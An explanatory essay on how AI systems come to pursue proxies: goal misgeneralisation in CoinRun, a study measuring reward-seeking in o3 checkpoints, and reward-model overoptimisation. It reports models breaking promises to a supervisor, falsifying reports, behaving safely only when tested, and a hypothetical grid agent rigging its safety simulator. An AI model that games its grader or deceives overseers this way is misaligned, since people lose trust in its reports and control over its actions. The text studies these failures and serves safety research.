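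More varied training largely solved the problem in CoinRun. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failures. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. In the maze with cheese, the agent kept relying on location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region. In all these cases, the designers knew which proxy the training had to make unreliable.

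### When the proxy is the mark itself

It is harder to stop a proxy from earning reward if the model has learned to pursue approval from its grader, the automated process that scores its answers in training. Moving the coin worked because running right then stopped earning the reward. But a model that aims for whatever the grader rewards scores highly in every training environment, however varied they are. If the grader makes a mistake, training even favours such a model over one that does what the designers wanted. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that greater variety in reinforcement learning can make this kind of reward-seeking more likely.

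Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for reward-seeking in OpenAI's language model o3. They used versions saved at different points during reinforcement learning that aimed at capability and included no safety training. A well-behaved model and a reward-seeker act alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so the team made two copies of each version and gave them opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The documents for the other copy reversed the two preferences.

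In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then turned out to need the tool to finish a programming task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

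The late version's honesty thus depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. In a companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team reports the same pattern in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports. In a simpler example from the post, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text showed that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

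Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained one model to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. A model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preferred coding style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

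The late o3 result is better evidence about goals than any altered photograph, because the model could do the task either way and its belief about the grader determined how it did so. But the result comes from a single training run without safety training, and the upward trend varied from test to test. The invented documents may also have had side effects. Both sets lowered the early version's rate of promise-breaking well below its starting level, perhaps because they mention honesty so often. Comparing the two copies should remove most of this effect.

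A model's ordinary score may not show that it has learned a shortcut. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four test environments in which language models learned shortcuts, such as overstating their confidence in an answer or behaving safely only when a situation looked like a test. In some cases the shortcut became more common while the model's ordinary score stayed the same or improved.

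### Searching for what a proxy overrates

The second route to a bad outcome is a search that finds the proxy's errors. Suppose a system scores many possible actions with a learned proxy and takes the one with the highest score. If the proxy scores some actions far too highly, a wide enough search will tend to find them, even if the system isn't trying to fool anyone. The panda attack similarly searched for pixel changes that would raise the network's loss.

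A small calculation shows how much this matters. Let a candidate's score be S = V + Z, where V is its true value and Z is the proxy's error. Let V and Z be independent standard normal variables, which follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the average true value of a candidate with score s:

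s × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(Z)) = s/2.

The largest of a million standard normal draws is about 4.9 on average. Scores have a variance of 2, so the best of a million scores is about √2 times as large, or 6.9. Only half of that, about 3.4, is true value. Someone who could see the true values directly would have found a candidate worth 4.9.

The result is worse if very large errors are more common than they would be under a bell curve (that is, if the errors have heavier tails). Suppose that one candidate in 10,000 also has a flaw that adds 10 points to its score but nothing to its value. A perturbation can similarly raise the "gibbon" score of a picture that contains no gibbon.

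| Candidates searched | Best score, normal errors | True value, normal errors | True value with rare flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 1 million | 6.9 | 3.4 | 1.8 |

When scoring errors are normally distributed, searching more candidates always improves the result, though by less than the scores rise. When a rare flaw inflates the score, searching 10,000 candidates gives a worse result than searching 1,000, because the winner usually has the flaw and is otherwise ordinary. Searching a million gives a somewhat better result than searching 10,000, because about a hundred candidates have the flaw and the winner is the best-scoring of them.

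Gao and colleagues measured the effect in 2022 on language models from the GPT-3 family. Their proxies were reward models, networks trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the people. Proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from its choices. The team then either trained a language model to please a proxy or used best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. For best-of-n, the true reward followed

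R = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones. The true reward rises until d = α/(2β) and then falls, and at twice that distance it is back where it started. The team had chosen this formula from data for n up to 1,000, and it also predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

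Normally distributed errors cannot explain the fall, because with them the true value keeps rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout its training data, a proxy may keep scoring longer answers higher even when the extra length no longer helps. Proxies with more parameters or more training data did better.

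Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the amount of feedback limits the gain. If the proxy learns from M comparisons and the KL divergence may not exceed K, the largest true gain grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K}).

Optimising harder stops helping once K passes about log M, and more feedback raises the limit very slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of log M, doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons allow would take 1,000⁴ comparisons, or a trillion. In experiments where a 70-billion-parameter model replaced the people, the predicted dependence on M fitted well, though for the smallest proxy log M fitted almost as well as its square root. With either fit, collecting more judgements of the same kind is a slow way to make a proxy safe to optimise.

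### Does the comparison with images hold?

The panda photograph alone is weak evidence about what an agent would pursue, because an attacker chose the perturbation and it changed the pixels only slightly, while a goal concerns much larger features of the world. But the CoinRun agent pursued the wrong goal without an attacker, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments the optimisation itself found the kind of errors an attacker would look for.

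Proxies are a greater danger for systems that search hard for high scores than for systems that mainly imitate, so the comparison applies much better to the first kind. Davis cites Grace's observation that image generators produce realistic faces and never leave out the nostrils, although nobody programmed them to include any. This suggests that learned concepts can be quite complete. Readers replied that a program that produces more examples like its training data isn't searching for extremes. Asking it only for results with an extraordinarily high score turns generation into a search. For example, if random button presses never get past the first boss of a video game, a model trained on such play has no examples of what comes next, so asking it for a winning game takes it beyond what it has learned.

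A more hopeful objection is that larger models learn more human-like concepts. Very large vision models do rely on shape much more than earlier networks did, and larger reward models withstood optimisation better. This partly answers the concern about the second mechanism, because a search has less to exploit when a proxy's errors are smaller. The objection is weaker against misgeneralised goals, because a model can have a good concept of what people want and still act on something else. The late version of o3 had read both what OpenAI's leadership wanted and what the grader rewarded, and it tended to follow the grader. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow as models learn more about their own situation, because a model needs a fairly good concept of its grader before it can pursue the grader's approval.

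The last objection is that real systems may never search far enough to do serious harm. Designers can limit the search, and Gao and colleagues found that a penalty on KL divergence worked much like stopping the training early. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, formalise this idea for agents that maximise a fixed proxy for how good an outcome is. Under their assumptions, they derive what they call Goldilocks' Law: an agent that acts at random does little harm and a sufficiently capable one causes a catastrophe, but an agent with limited capabilities can do better than either.

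Their theorem also estimates how much designers would have to specify to make an unlimited agent safe. The number of bits of information about people's preferences that the proxy must contain is at least

D / p.

Here D grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome, and p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the outcome most likely to be reachable. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs a million times D bits, because most of the safe outcomes it identifies will be impossible to reach. The theorem assumes that information about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which an agent can generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. Trained networks generalise more widely than that, so in practice the proxy may need far fewer bits.

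Limiting the search is a good answer if designers know where to stop. Gao and colleagues could see the peak because a model standing in for people scored every answer. Nobody has such a score for real human interests, and companies have a reason to keep searching, since much of a powerful system's value would come from solutions people would not have thought of. Marklund and colleagues imagine an agent that runs the software of an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing safety simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The grid would seem to be getting safer on both measures until a major blackout.
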